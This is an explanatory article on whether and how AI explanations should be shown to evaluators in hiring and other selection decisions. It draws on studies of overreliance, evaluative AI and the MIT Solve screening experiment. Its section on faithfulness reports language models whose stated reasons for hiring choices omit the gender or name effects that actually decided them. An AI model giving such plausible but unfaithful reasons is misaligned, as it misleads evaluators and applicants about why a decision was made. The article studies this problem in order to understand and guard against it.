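# When AI explanations should be shown in high-stakes selection, and who decides

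## How AI takes part in selection decisions

A selection decision determines which applicants get a job, a study place, a loan, a grant or a similar good. Employers, universities, lenders and funders now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. A program scores, ranks or sorts the applicants, and a person, the evaluator, follows or rejects its recommendation. Many of these programs also give an explanation, meaning any statement of why the AI recommended what it did. People disagree about whether, when and in what form evaluators should see these explanations. They also disagree about whether applicants should get them, and about who should settle these questions.

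Suppose a logistics company has 400 applications for stock analyst jobs and 40 interview places. An AI system marks each application "advance" or "reject" and attaches a reason, and one recruiter makes the final choice. At three minutes per application, the recruiter would need 20 hours to read them all. Many recruiters work faster. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study of software-engineering recruitment in which the median was 31 seconds per résumé. Applicant 217 has four years' experience in stock control, a fourteen-month gap since the last job, and no mention of SQL, the database language that the advertisement asks for. The AI gives this application 46 points, below the cut-off of 60, so the recruiter sees it marked "reject".

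### From application to appeal

Before anyone applies, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) picks a vendor and tells it what a good applicant looks like. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scored every new applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some employers preferred to see colour codes or five tiers. On average, 41.8 percent of applications scored below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues did not observe the employers'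 decisions, but they reasonably treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

How much authority the AI has determines whether an explanation can reach the evaluator. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, distinguish systems where the AI decides alone, where it screens applicants before a person decides among those who pass, and where it only makes suggestions to a person who decides. If the logistics company's recruiter opens all 400 files, she or he can read the reason against applicant 217. If the recruiter opens only the files marked "advance", nobody inside the company reads that reason, and only the applicant might still want it.

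Where the recruiter does open the file, the company can place the explanation at different moments:

- before the recruiter reads the file, for instance in the list of applicants, so that the recruiter starts on the résumé already knowing the AI's reason;
- beside the recommendation, on the same screen as the résumé;
- after the recruiter has recorded a judgment of their own, an arrangement known here as judging first;
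- on request, behind a button that a hurried recruiter may never press.

The company can also give reasons after the decision, either in the rejection letter or on appeal, when a second person reviews the file. Wang and colleagues treat explanation and appeal as separate features of a hiring system, and a company can offer the letter without the appeal. Applicant 217 could then receive a letter that mentions SQL but have no way to change the result, because only contestation, an effective challenge to the decision, can do that.

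### How widely employers use AI

SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39 percent had AI in their human-resources function and 27 percent used it in recruiting, the most common area. Among extra-large organisations, 60 percent had AI in human resources, compared with 33 percent of small ones. Some uses were routine, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. AI was also used to match candidates with jobs, the only one of these uses that comes close to a recommendation about a person. It is less clear whether the use of AI is growing. Wang and colleagues cite earlier SHRM surveys that put its use for human-resources tasks at 26 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025, so the newest figure is slightly lower than the previous one. A change in the sample or the wording could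 account for the drop.

Much higher figures also circulate, usually from a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 90 percent of executives whose firms had a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank applicants. That figure excludes firms without such a system and includes simple filters that check a résumé against the listed requirements. In the same survey, 88 percent agreed that their systems screen out qualified people whose résumés do not match the job description exactly.

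Official statistics do not capture informal use of AI. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies screen applicants with general-purpose language models without adapting them, and cite anecdotes of individual recruiters doing so without their employer's approval. They offer this as a hypothesis because companies keep such arrangements secret.

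Employers may also misjudge how much they have delegated to AI. For *Recruitment rewired*, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, which Chambers quotes in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part. According to Chambers, the employers did not realise this. They had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so the finding can't be used to estimate a national rate. But it makes a company's claim that "the AI suggests and our recruiter decides" weak evidence of what happens to the files marked "reject".

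### Kinds of explanation

The same recommendation can come with very different kinds of reasons. The table gives one example line of each kind for applicant 217, assuming every file starts at 58 points.

| Kind | What it contains | Example for applicant 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The facts that moved the score, and by how much | SQL missing: −14. Employment gap: −9. Stock-control experience: +11. Total: 46. |
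| Counterfactual | What would have had to differ for another recommendation | With SQL on the résumé, the score would have been 60 and the recommendation "advance". |
| General criteria | What the system weighs for all applicants | The system weighs software skills, relevant experience and continuity of employment, in that order. |
| Narrative | Reasons in ordinary prose, written by a language model | The applicant has solid stock-control experience, but the role calls for stronger data skills than the résumé shows. |
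| Displayed model reasoning | The working text that a language model produces on the way to its answer | The advertisement asks for SQL. The résumé lists only spreadsheets. There is also a gap. With 40 places for 400 people, this is a reject. |

General criteria are a global explanation because they cover the logic of the whole system, while the other kinds in the table are local because they concern one applicant. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) added feature importance, counterfactuals and general criteria to copies of a real vendor's ranking screen and tested how well human-resources managers understood them. To prepare the experiment, they looked at the screens shown in vendors' advertising, most of which had no explanation. One screen showed an applicant ranked first with an A grade, despite a much lower skill match than the applicants further down, and did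 not explain the order.

These kinds of explanation also differ in how easy they are to check. The company can test the counterfactual by adding SQL to applicant 217's file and running it through the system again. If the new score is below 60, the explanation was wrong. The explanation "stronger data skills than the résumé shows" is harder to check because it makes no prediction that definite.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

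An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the recommendation. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that had no influence. Researchers can look for both faults by changing only one fact in the input and comparing the answers with the stated reasons.

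Luo and colleagues reproduce an earlier test of this sort, in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, the model preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept ages and skills the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and often cited age, but never gender.

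Such gaps can arise because a language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by producing text that plausibly follows the text so far. That process doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the computation behind the recommendation. Résumés make the problem worse because almost any résumé contains grounds for both accepting and rejecting the candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names, for a post with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview slots. The résumé passed under the name Tamika Williams, and the stated reason was that skills from a career in government and the military would transfer. It failed under the name Todd Baker, partly on the stated ground that the same career was a doubtful fit for a technology company. A recruiter who saw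 only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

A single pair could be an accident, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second run, but chance is a less likely explanation for the wider pattern. Interview rates in this setting were 10 to 11 percent higher for Black and female candidates, and in the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the name, the model's displayed reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Screening a résumé does not require intermediate reasoning steps, but Karvonen and Marks suggest that displayed reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs those steps to reach an answer.

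Other evidence is kinder to these explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other language models a question and a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and had them predict its answer to a question that differed in one or two facts. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

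gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent, of their errors. Across 18 models, this gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers written by a different model, even a stronger one. That counts against having a second model write the reasons afterwards.

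Yet between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction. The larger models did better than the smallest ones, but about 6 to 8 percent of their explanations were still highly misleading. In the file of 400 applicants, 6 percent would be 24 people, though this is only a rough guide because the tests used data on matters such as staff turnover, income and heart disease, not job applications. The two sets of findings are compatible because an explanation can name real criteria, and so be informative on average, but omit the fact that decided a particular case.

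### Who reads explanations, and who sets the rules

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a particular reader understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. By that definition, whether an explanation is good depends on who is reading it. The recruiter has minutes to decide whether to trust the "reject" on this file. Applicant 217 wants to know whether the company made a mistake, perhaps by missing the SQL listed on the résumé's second page, and what to change before the next application. An auditor is interested in all 400 files together. A court asks whether the stated reason was the true one and whether it was lawful.

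One of these readers can easily see a fault that another cannot. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified applicants whom an AI system rejects. One receives a courteous letter that explains what leadership experience the application failed to show and suggests trying again. The other, whose name suggests she is a Black woman, receives a single sentence about not meeting the requirements. Neither applicant can see the difference, but an auditor who compares the letters can.

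Several parties could decide what explanation each reader gets. The vendor determines what the software can display, and one vendor can serve many employers (pymetrics alone screened applicants for 156). The deployer chooses which displays to switch on and whether rejection letters include reasons. The evaluator may be able to open or ignore an explanation. Regulators can set a minimum requirement, and legal duties to explain already exist in some places. Staff representatives can negotiate over the tools recruiters must use.

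### Why the right answer often stays unknown

Many studies of AI advice come from medicine, but diagnosis differs from selection in that a later test or the course of the illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right. The logistics company will learn something about the 40 people it interviews and more about the few it hires, but nothing about the other 360. If applicant 217 would have made an excellent analyst, the company's records will never show that the "reject" was a false rejection.

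Economists call this the selective-labels problem. Li and colleagues faced it when they compared prediction models with the recruiters of a large American firm, and they worked around it in three ways. First, they looked only at applicants the firm had interviewed. Those with higher model scores were more likely to be hired, while recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. Second, they estimated the outcomes of applicants without an interview from those of interviewed people with similar résumés, a method that works only if recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. By this estimate, the firm would have hired 32 percent of the people picked by a standard prediction model, compared with 10 percent of those picked by recruiters. Third, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners. Some people near the borderline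 got an interview by luck, so their results give some evidence about similar people who did not get one.

All three methods measure whether the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted, which depends partly on another human judgment. Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only a small subset of those hired.

Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by creating comparisons with a known right answer. From 186 real job advertisements, they generated pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and more, so any sound screener should prefer that applicant. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96 percent of pairs, and several other models did worse. The method is rigorous for these easy comparisons, but it can't establish the right choice between applicant 217, who has experience but no SQL, and a rival who has SQL but no experience.

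The missing outcomes also distort what a company can learn about its own recruiter. If the AI wrongly advises rejecting applicant 217 and the recruiter interviews the applicant anyway, the company may find out that the recruiter was right to reject the advice, which is called a productive override. If the recruiter follows the same wrong advice, which is called overreliance, the company gets no evidence of the mistake because it never sees the applicant's work. Many employers don't look for such evidence anyway. In SHRM's survey, 56 percent of the professionals said that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. To count overreliance on rejections, researchers generally have to run experiments with recommendations that they already know are wrong.

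## Three views of what evaluators should be shown

When the logistics company's recruiter opens applicant 217's file, the screen could show the AI's "reject" with the reasons for it, the "reject" alone, or only the résumé until the recruiter has recorded a judgment. Each design has serious defenders. They all want evaluators to follow correct recommendations and override wrong ones, but they disagree about which design is most likely to achieve this.

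### Reasons with every recommendation

The first argument for always showing reasons is that recruiters need them to oversee the AI. A recruiter who sees only "reject, 46 points" can't check how the AI reached that score. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats understanding how an AI produced its output as the basis for controlling it. If the screen shows feature importance, the recruiter can see that the AI deducted 14 points for missing SQL and look for it on the résumé's second page. The recruiter can also question whether the AI should deduct nine points for a fourteen-month gap.

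On this account, even a bad explanation is useful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the intuition that people who see an incorrect explanation will scrutinise the recommendation more carefully and be less likely to follow it in error. The paper also reports that earlier experiments had failed to support this.

Seeing a system's reasons also lets evaluators add what they alone know. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system that makes the best recommendation its data allow, and a decision-maker who knows something more. The data and this extra knowledge together show that the recommendation is terrible, but the decision-maker can't combine them without seeing what the system relied on. Suppose the recruiter knows that the warehouse team is about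 to switch to software that writes its own database queries. A recruiter who sees only "reject" can't tell that this matters for applicant 217. If the system also shows "SQL missing: −14", the recruiter can add the points back, which brings the score to the cut-off of 60. A later audit can't replace this, because the auditor doesn't know what the recruiter knew that day.

The remaining argument is that someone must be able to answer to the applicant. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines accountability as others being able to examine, justify and contest a decision, and points out that better accuracy does not provide this. But the paper, which deals with matching patients to clinical trials, also finds that language models give reasons that don't fit their decisions. Its remedy is to have a language model translate the eligibility rules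 into formal logic and a separate program derive the decision, so that the derivation serves as the reason. This requires written rules like those of clinical trials, and few employers could define a good stock analyst that exactly, so most selection systems probably couldn't offer reasons of this quality.

### The bare recommendation, with reasons kept for audits

People who would withhold reasons from evaluators think fluent reasons persuade whether or not they are right. They still want other people to read the reasons, so they do not necessarily want less transparency. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in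 which people followed AI advice more often when it came with explanations, even if their content was random. One hypothesis is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A recruiter who does this would be reassured by either of the opposite reasons given for Tamika Williams's and Todd Baker's identical résumés.

Reading the reasons can also replace checking the file. A two-sentence narrative takes a few seconds to read, a résumé takes three minutes, and there are 400 résumés. If the narrative mentions only what supports the "reject", a recruiter who checks those points will find them accurate and may stop there. A recruiter who wonders about a bare "reject" can look only at the application. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the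 screening of early-stage innovations. Compared with bare recommendations, narrative explanations raised compliance with the AI but did not improve the quality of decisions.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) also warns that explanations that don't suit their users can create a false sense of control or be used to shift responsibility. The logistics company could cite a sensible reason in every file as proof that its recruiter had considered each applicant, even if the recruiter had only clicked "confirm" 400 times.

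Under this arrangement the system still produces reasons, but they go to auditors, who have time to compare files and test whether the reasons are faithful. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that explaining recommendations helps decision-makers much, but still sees a use for explainable AI in verification and regulation.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) showing no statistically significant difference in performance between people given explanations and people given only the AI's output. If that also holds for selection, the time recruiters spend reading explanations is wasted. But the average could also stay the same if explanations help on some files and hurt on others. Miller points out that a recommendation alone leaves evaluators with only the system's general accuracy and their own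 expertise to go by. General accuracy is the same for every file, so recruiters can't use it to decide which "reject" to doubt. Experts then tend to fall back on their own judgment, while novices follow the AI too often.

### Judging first

Supporters of judging first think that the other two designs show the AI's output too early. They worry about anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learned first. A recruiter who has already seen "reject" may read the résumé looking for faults. If the recruiter records "interview" or "reject" before seeing the AI's output, that output becomes a second opinion, and disagreements show which files deserve more time. A recruiter who wants to know why the AI disagreed can then read its reasons.

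*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes several designs meant to make people think before they follow an AI's recommendation. The evaluator may have to judge first, ask for the recommendation, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another design shows the explanation but never the recommendation. Miller also describes an AI that intervenes only if it disagrees with the evaluator by more than a set amount. If the recruiter and the AI agreed to within that amount on 340 of the 400 applications, the recruiter would read reasons for only 60.

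*Adjust for Trust* tests a related idea, showing supporting reasons only when the user's trust in the AI is low. The hypothesis is that reasons will then stop people from dismissing good advice without an equal increase in how often they follow bad advice. In selection, the software would have to estimate the recruiter's trust, whereas it can easily detect a disagreement once the recruiter has recorded a judgment.

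Critics reply that judging first replaces one anchor with another. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people may cling to their own first guess, and that many real decisions have no stage at which a person judges alone. At the logistics company, that stage would take 20 hours, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Experiments on the order of judgment and advice have had mixed results. Miller notes that designs of this kind slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least.

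### Miller's proposal: evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks all these designs share the mistake of being built around the AI's answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always says what you should do and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never supplies an answer. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That result reflects which friend people like to imagine having, and is weak evidence about which would improve their decisions. Miller compares today's explainable AI to Bluster, and says that having evaluators judge first is like Bluster pausing before he speaks.

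His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, would work roughly like this for applicant 217. The recruiter considers an interview and asks for the evidence. The system lists four years in stock control in favour, and the missing SQL and the employment gap against. The recruiter can then ask for the evidence on rejection, or compare applicant 217 with another applicant. The system gives no score or verdict. A counterfactual explanation offers less because it doesn't explain why a different decision might be right for the applicant as they are.

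Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. They tend to find a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence on each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Reasons that defend a recommendation do not help with that search, because they include only the evidence for it.

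Le and colleagues turned the proposal into a working system by calculating a weight of evidence for each fact:

weight of fact x for option h = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 30 percent of good analysts leave SQL off their résumés, compared with 60 percent of poor ones. The ratio is one half, and the weight is its natural logarithm, −0.69, so the missing SQL counts against applicant 217 being a good analyst. The system can add the weights of different facts if the facts are independent of one another, given whether the option is true.

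In a test of the system, 302 lay people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence on all three options but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, 74 percent of answers in the first group matched its prediction, compared with 53 percent in the second. When the AI was right, 18 percent of answers in the first group differed from its prediction, compared with 24 percent in the second. The second group scored better on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones, and took no longer. But evidence can also mislead people. For one house, the evidence pointed to "medium" and every participant chose "medium", but the true answer was "high".

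A later experiment had less favourable results. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw recommendations, those who explored evidence without one, and those who had no AI. Recommendations reduced the amount of evidence people required before they said that the theme was present, most of all among people who also received an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation required about as much as those without AI. Benk and Miller regard a stable threshold as valuable in itself, though an employer might reply that it did not improve accuracy. Exploring evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

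Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise presents evaluative AI as a better fit for experts whose decisions have serious consequences, though it takes more mental effort. The logistics company might therefore use it to choose among the 40 people it interviews, but probably not to screen 400 applications. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building such systems on computational argumentation, a formal way to represent claims with the arguments for and against them, so that people can contest the result.

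### When it pays to follow the AI more often

Much of the disagreement can be expressed in three numbers. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the share of right ones that the evaluator overrides, and *v* the share of wrong ones that the evaluator overrides. If there are only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, so

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

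The first part counts the right recommendations that the evaluator follows, and the second counts productive overrides.

Suppose the company's recruiter, without explanations, overrides 10 percent of right recommendations and 40 percent of wrong ones. Explanations make the recruiter more compliant in general and cut these figures to 5 and 20 percent. If the AI is right about 320 of the 400 applicants, the recruiter without explanations follows 288 right recommendations and corrects 32 wrong ones. With explanations, the recruiter follows 304 and corrects 16. Both add up to 320 correct decisions. At other levels of AI accuracy, the totals differ:

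| Share of recommendations that are right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.90 |

An explanation that lowers both override rates improves accuracy only if *a* times the fall in *u* is greater than (1 − *a*) times the fall in *v*. Here *v* falls four times as far as *u*, so accuracy improves only if right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than four to one.

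The last column qualifies the improvement in the bottom row. When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, explanations improve accuracy only because they discourage the recruiter from interfering, and the company would make fewer mistakes with no recruiter at all. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging explanations by accuracy alone. Accuracy may rise only because people follow the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

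Judging first could have the opposite effect. Suppose it makes the recruiter more independent and raises *u* to 0.15 and *v* to 0.60. Accuracy is then 0.775, 0.80 and 0.825 in the three rows, so judging first helps with the weakest AI but hurts with the strongest. Defenders of explanations hope for a display that lowers *u* and raises *v*, which is the only kind that is better at every level of AI accuracy. With *u* at 0.05 and *v* at 0.50, the recruiter would reach 0.815, 0.86 and 0.905, and beat the AI alone each time.

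Real experiments have produced patterns similar to the invented one. Jakubik and colleagues had 121 lay people decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right about eight of them. As an explanation, some participants also saw the financial result the AI predicted for lending and for refusing. They overrode 29 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 38 percent for those without explanations, but they also followed more of the right ones. Accuracy was about 66 percent in both groups. The differences were not statistically significant in this small pilot study, but they resemble the middle row of the table, where two changes cancel out.

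In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. There was no detectable loss of productive overrides similar to the one above. Written explanations raised the share of right recommendations that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 40.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. By the formula, accuracy rose from about 62 to 65 percent, but people who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 percent.

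In the house-price study, Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any display that makes people follow the AI less. The formula fits this study only loosely, because there were three price bands and people who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Even if they had always chosen the right one, the evidence-only display would have lost its accuracy advantage once the AI was right more than about 76 percent of the time.

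### When a false rejection costs more

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, but the company may not. Suppose it considers a false rejection three times as bad as a wrong advance, because the first loses a good analyst and the second only wastes an hour on an interview. The effect of explanations then depends on what the AI recommended, because a recruiter who follows a wrong "reject" does more harm than one who follows a wrong "advance".

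The next table uses the same override rates as before and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Each wrong advance loses 1 point and each false rejection loses 3.

| 100 recommendations to | Explanations | False rejections | Wrong advances | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | No | 12 | 8 | 44 |
| Reject | Yes | 16 | 4 | 52 |
| Advance | No | 8 | 12 | 36 |
| Advance | Yes | 4 | 16 | 28 |

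Every row has 20 mistakes, but explanations raise the total penalty for "reject" files and lower it for "advance" files. For "reject" files, explanations would lower the penalty only if the AI were right more than about 92 percent of the time, while for "advance" files about 57 percent would be enough. When there are few places, most files are rejections. If the AI marks 360 applications "reject" and 40 "advance", explanations raise the total penalty from about 173 to 198 points, while the number of mistakes stays at 80. On these figures, the company should explain its "advance" recommendations and show its "reject" recommendations without explanations.

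The loan pilot suggests that the danger for "reject" files is real. When the AI predicted a loss on a loan, people who saw explanations followed its advice 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people who didn't, though the difference again fell short of statistical significance. Jakubik and colleagues trace most of the extra overreliance to recommendations not to lend. They had expected this because people tend to fear losses more than they value gains of the same size.

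The three-to-one ratio is open to dispute. With only 40 interview places, a wrong advance may push out a good applicant, and that loss is far greater than an hour. The company also has little reason to set the ratio high, because it never finds out about its false rejections, whereas applicant 217 bears all the harm of one. Whoever chooses the ratio partly decides whether explanations look worthwhile. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures results in payoffs instead of accuracy. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by people's inability to tell which recommendations are right. A company could reduce the first loss by getting its recruiter to follow the AI more or less often, but the second shrinks only if the recruiter gets better at telling good recommendations from bad.

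### The facts in dispute

People can hold different values about who owes applicants an answer and still settle much of this argument with evidence. They would need to know the following:

- Do explanations make evaluators override more of the wrong recommendations, or fewer of all recommendations? Defenders of explanations expect the former and their critics the latter.
- How often do evaluators know something relevant that the AI does not, and do explanations help them use it? A recruiter who has only the résumé that the AI also read may have little to add.
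- Do evaluators who see a bare recommendation go back to the application, or do they simply accept the recommendation faster?
- After judging first, do evaluators change their minds when the AI is right, or do they defend what they wrote?
- How often is the AI right, counted separately for "advance" and "reject"? The company has almost no data on its "reject" files, so it may not know which row of the table it is in.

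## Do explanations help evaluators catch the AI's mistakes?

In the most direct test in selection, the field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at MIT Solve, narrative explanations mostly didn't help evaluators catch the AI's mistakes. Results from other tasks are largely similar, with exceptions that depend on how easily people can check the reasons. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that finds and funds social enterprises, has much the same problem as the logistics company. More than 2,200 teams applied to its 2024 competitions, and its staff usually turn down about half of all applications at a first screening. Winners get $10,000, access to more funding and nine months of support.

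### How the MIT Solve experiment worked

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, uses 48 applications chosen at random from the 531 in a health equity competition. MIT Solve's screeners ask five questions about each application and reject it at the first "no". Is it complete and intelligible? Does the team have at least a prototype? Does the project address the competition's theme? Does it use technology? Is it good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on? The screeners consider the questions about the prototype, theme and technology objective, because they can be answered with facts from the application. They consider completeness and overall quality matters of opinion.

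The AI was GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. Lane and colleagues gave it examples of past decisions on each question, and it then wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated the probability that the application would pass. They treated anything under 75 percent as a failure, so GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 applications. They describe the reasons as plausible text that fits the recommendation, and do not claim that the reasons reflect how GPT-4 reached it.

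The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, although press accounts have called all 228 experienced. Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: without a recommendation, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and the narrative. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. In every condition, evaluators could also open an AI-written summary of the application, so the experiment isolates what recommendations and narratives add but doesn't measure how people judge with no AI at all.

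### More agreement on matters of opinion

The table gives the percentage of evaluators' decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation. Evaluators in the "no recommendation" column never saw it, so their figures show how often evaluators would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
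| Reject on an objective question | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Reject on a subjective question | 24 | 44 | 56 |

Recommendations raised agreement in every row, but narratives raised it further only when GPT-4 rejected an application on a subjective question. If narratives had no effect in those cases, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. For objective rejections, the gap between 82 and 79 could easily be due to chance.

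An evaluator can check an AI explanation's claim that a team has no prototype by looking for one in the application. Whether the application deserves an outside reviewer's time is harder to check because no single line settles it, so the evaluator has little evidence to weigh against a confident explanation.

Following the AI more often isn't necessarily worse. The programme needed to turn down about half of the applications, but evaluators passed 68 percent without recommendations. Lane and colleagues learned from interviews that screeners often pass applicants when they see no clear reason to reject them. The pass rate fell to 62 percent with recommendations alone and to 57 percent with narratives. Whether this improved the screening depends on which additional applications the evaluators rejected.

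### More false rejections

The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with expert ratings of the same applications. The newest version of the paper, from 2026, uses four experts as its benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the findings by the consultancy Okoone. Recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but recommendations with narratives did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's finding that narratives substantially increased false rejections. Narratives also led evaluators to advance fewer weak applications, so they made evaluators stricter but no better at telling good applications from bad ones.

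Charles Ayoubi, one of the authors, described the size of the effect in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application that the experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80 percent of the time. Those who also saw the narrative overrode it 40 percent of the time. If the logistics company's AI wrongly rejected 30 good applicants and the recruiter opened every file, then at these rates the recruiter would overturn 24 of the rejections without narratives and 12 with them.

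That is a very large effect, and it probably comes from very few applications. In the 2024 draft, evaluators overrode about 40 percent of all recommendations to reject without a narrative and 35 percent with one. If narratives did not change how often evaluators overrode correct rejections, a 40-point fall for wrong rejections would fit the overall 5-point fall if about one rejection in eight was wrong, or three or four of the 28. Dozens of people judged each of these applications, but two unusually persuasive narratives could account for most of the result. The direction of the effect is credible because it matches the pattern for subjective rejections, but Ayoubi's percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in hiring.

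The researchers also chose how strict the AI would be, setting the threshold at 75 percent because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. They call the figure somewhat arbitrary. With a lower threshold, GPT-4 would have rejected fewer good applications, so its narratives would have had fewer chances to do harm. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its explanations for the remaining ones might be more persuasive. An experiment with GPT-4 can't show which of these two effects would matter more.

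Organisations sometimes want stricter evaluators. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest narratives could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where missing a problem is worse than investigating a false alarm. An employer with many more good applicants than places might also prefer stricter evaluators. It would then be accepting false rejections to save interview time, and could no longer present the narratives as protection against the AI's errors.

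### What evaluators did with the narratives

The findings on decision quality vary somewhat between versions. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than people without recommendations. In the 2024 draft and the 2026 version, only recommendations without narratives improved decisions. Narratives did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone in any version.

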